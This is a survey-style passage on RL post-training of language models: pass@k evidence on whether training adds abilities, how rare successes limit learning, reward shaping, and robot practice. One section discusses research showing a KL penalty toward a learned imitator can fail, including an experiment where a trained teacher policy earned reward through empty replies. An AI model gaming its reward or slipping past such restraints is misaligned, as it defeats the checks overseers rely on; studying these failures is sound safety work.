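Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of success in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 11% to 45%, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

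Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of open models. The trained models scored higher for small k, and the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. The base model was also fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one, raised the score at every k because it adds outside data.

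Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On one benchmark, the base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

When training compares each answer with the average of its group, a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because none scores above the average. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a learner needs. They trained small language models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a player whose key keeps failing should switch tools.

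When the early training data contained a switch of tools in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. About 10 such groups gave a run a 10% chance of learning, 35 gave it a 50% chance, and 80 gave it a 90% chance. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle. One of them did so even though it had never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds.

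The form of the reward also affects what a model can learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned. They report that a reward for partial success, such as getting closer to the right wording, can teach a behaviour that the model almost never produces at first.

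Other researchers have found gains that look like new abilities:

- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. Training that first rewarded partial progress and later only full success led to sudden mastery.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, though the model increasingly lost others.
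- *KARL* (2026) reports on an agent that searches for information. With two attempts, the trained agent scored higher than its base model did with 16.
- *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses experiments in which a model already had the separate skills for a task, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them.

Some of these findings are consistent with the reweighting account. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts, so some "unsolvable" problems were probably solvable, but only rarely. Reweighting alone could also produce the search agent's result. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 10% to 60%, at least one of two attempts would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 81% for 16 attempts by the base model. The evidence on combined skills is harder to explain by reweighting. It resembles stitching, since only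 the individual skills were present beforehand, not their combination.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as everything it could solve with unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some small probability, so by that definition almost any problem with a written solution is inside the boundary from the start. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually succeed, and they base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts. In practice, a model can learn to solve the problems it gets right often enough during training, and a larger budget, partial rewards or easier practice problems can change which problems those are. Results from open models of 2025 therefore do not show the limit for later systems with far more training.

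### When closeness to an imitator is a weak restraint

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy near behaviour that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it may fail when it measures divergence from a learned imitation of those people. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator's training data don't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

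The argument has four premises:

1. In a novel situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that the person would never take, because its data cannot exclude them.
2. A reward-seeking policy can find such actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

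A policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, which is dangerous if the reward leaves out something people care about.

The proof considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts that the person will maximise the reward. The two cannot be distinguished using data from before the event, just as the value of the untried action C could not be learned from records of A. If the counterpart takes 10 more bits to describe, it keeps at least 1/1,024 of the original hypothesis's weight. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 7 nats, however long it continues. More data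 about the person leaves this relative weight unchanged and only reduces the number of simple events that have never happened, which the paper proves occurs extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the imitator and the environment. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. It had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. Many of the trained teachers' replies were empty, because a silent student counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward. These replies used most of their KL budget at the start, because after a few of them Mixtral assigned high probability to more. A budget of 10 lets a policy always produce a pattern that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Another language model judged the untrained teacher's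 conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the budget of 10 and 89% with the budget of 20.

The experiment supports the claims about exploiting an imitator's doubt and about simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether the best policies are simple in general, and that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. One could object that the theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. The puzzle and quotation experiments support this objection by showing how easily training misses rare behaviour when partial success earns no reward. The objection is weaker when the reward guides the learner step by step, as it did for the silent teacher, and a more capable learner could find the policy by planning.

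Their proposed remedy uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses about how a person acts give a dangerous action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, and give the remaining probability to a safe action. Averaging them would give the dangerous action a probability of about 1.3%. The cautious imitator gives it 0% and the safe action 97%, and asks a person for help the remaining 3% of the time. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, and a policy tied this closely to people may also lose some of the benefit of superhuman ability.

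### Robots that practise

Ni and colleagues observe that developers of both robots and language models now routinely follow offline training with learning from later experience. One example is π\*0.6, a robot policy that Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. Its training starts with offline reinforcement learning on data that include human demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, and an operator sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A value network estimates which actions brought the robot closer to success, and the policy trains again on the demonstrations, attempts and corrections, with the better actions labeled.

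The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The corrections serve the same purpose as the expert's answers in DAgger. The robot's own attempts add the results of its mistakes, which demonstrations lack. The reported gains come from both sources together, so they do not show how much the robot would have improved from its own attempts alone.
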